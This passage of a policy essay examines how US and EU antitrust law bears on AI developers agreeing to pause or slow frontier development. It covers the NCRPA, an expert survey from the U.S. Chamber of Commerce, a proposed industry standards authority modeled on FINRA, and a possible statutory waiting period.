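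Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the effects of qualifying joint research, and a losing defendant can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, through a process that is open, temporary and subject to review. The amendment would suit Alaga and Schuett's pauses fairly well, but it would poorly suit a general limit on the rate of progress, which no particular discovery would trigger.

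Most specialists seem to prefer guidance to an antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the answers of a group of antitrust experts without naming them or saying how many there were. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. One warned that some industries had used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for testing and threat reports.

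The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have weaker protection from antitrust law than FINRA, the body it is modeled on. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and generally has to approve its rules, and the Supreme Court has held that such supervision can displace antitrust law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan for their authority to operate without it, so if the authority limited the pace of AI development, a court would probably treat the limit as an agreement among three competitors.

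One of the Chamber's experts wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models directly, because the developers had shown that they would not protect the public on their own. If a regulator set the limit, developers would not need an agreement. Amodei wants Congress to set such a limit by imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days on research with new models. This would also bind American developers that would never have signed a private agreement. But Congress might set a bad limit and take years to correct it, and incumbents could still lobby for rules that newcomers can't afford.

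Even if American authorities approved a private agreement, the European Commission could still object to it if it affected European customers. The Commission would have weaker grounds to object if American law forced the companies to slow down, because Article 101 generally doesn't apply to conduct that a law gives companies no freedom to avoid.

Developers can ask for such a law together, because American antitrust law generally doesn't punish competitors for petitioning the government. Even the subscribers suing the developers don't object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
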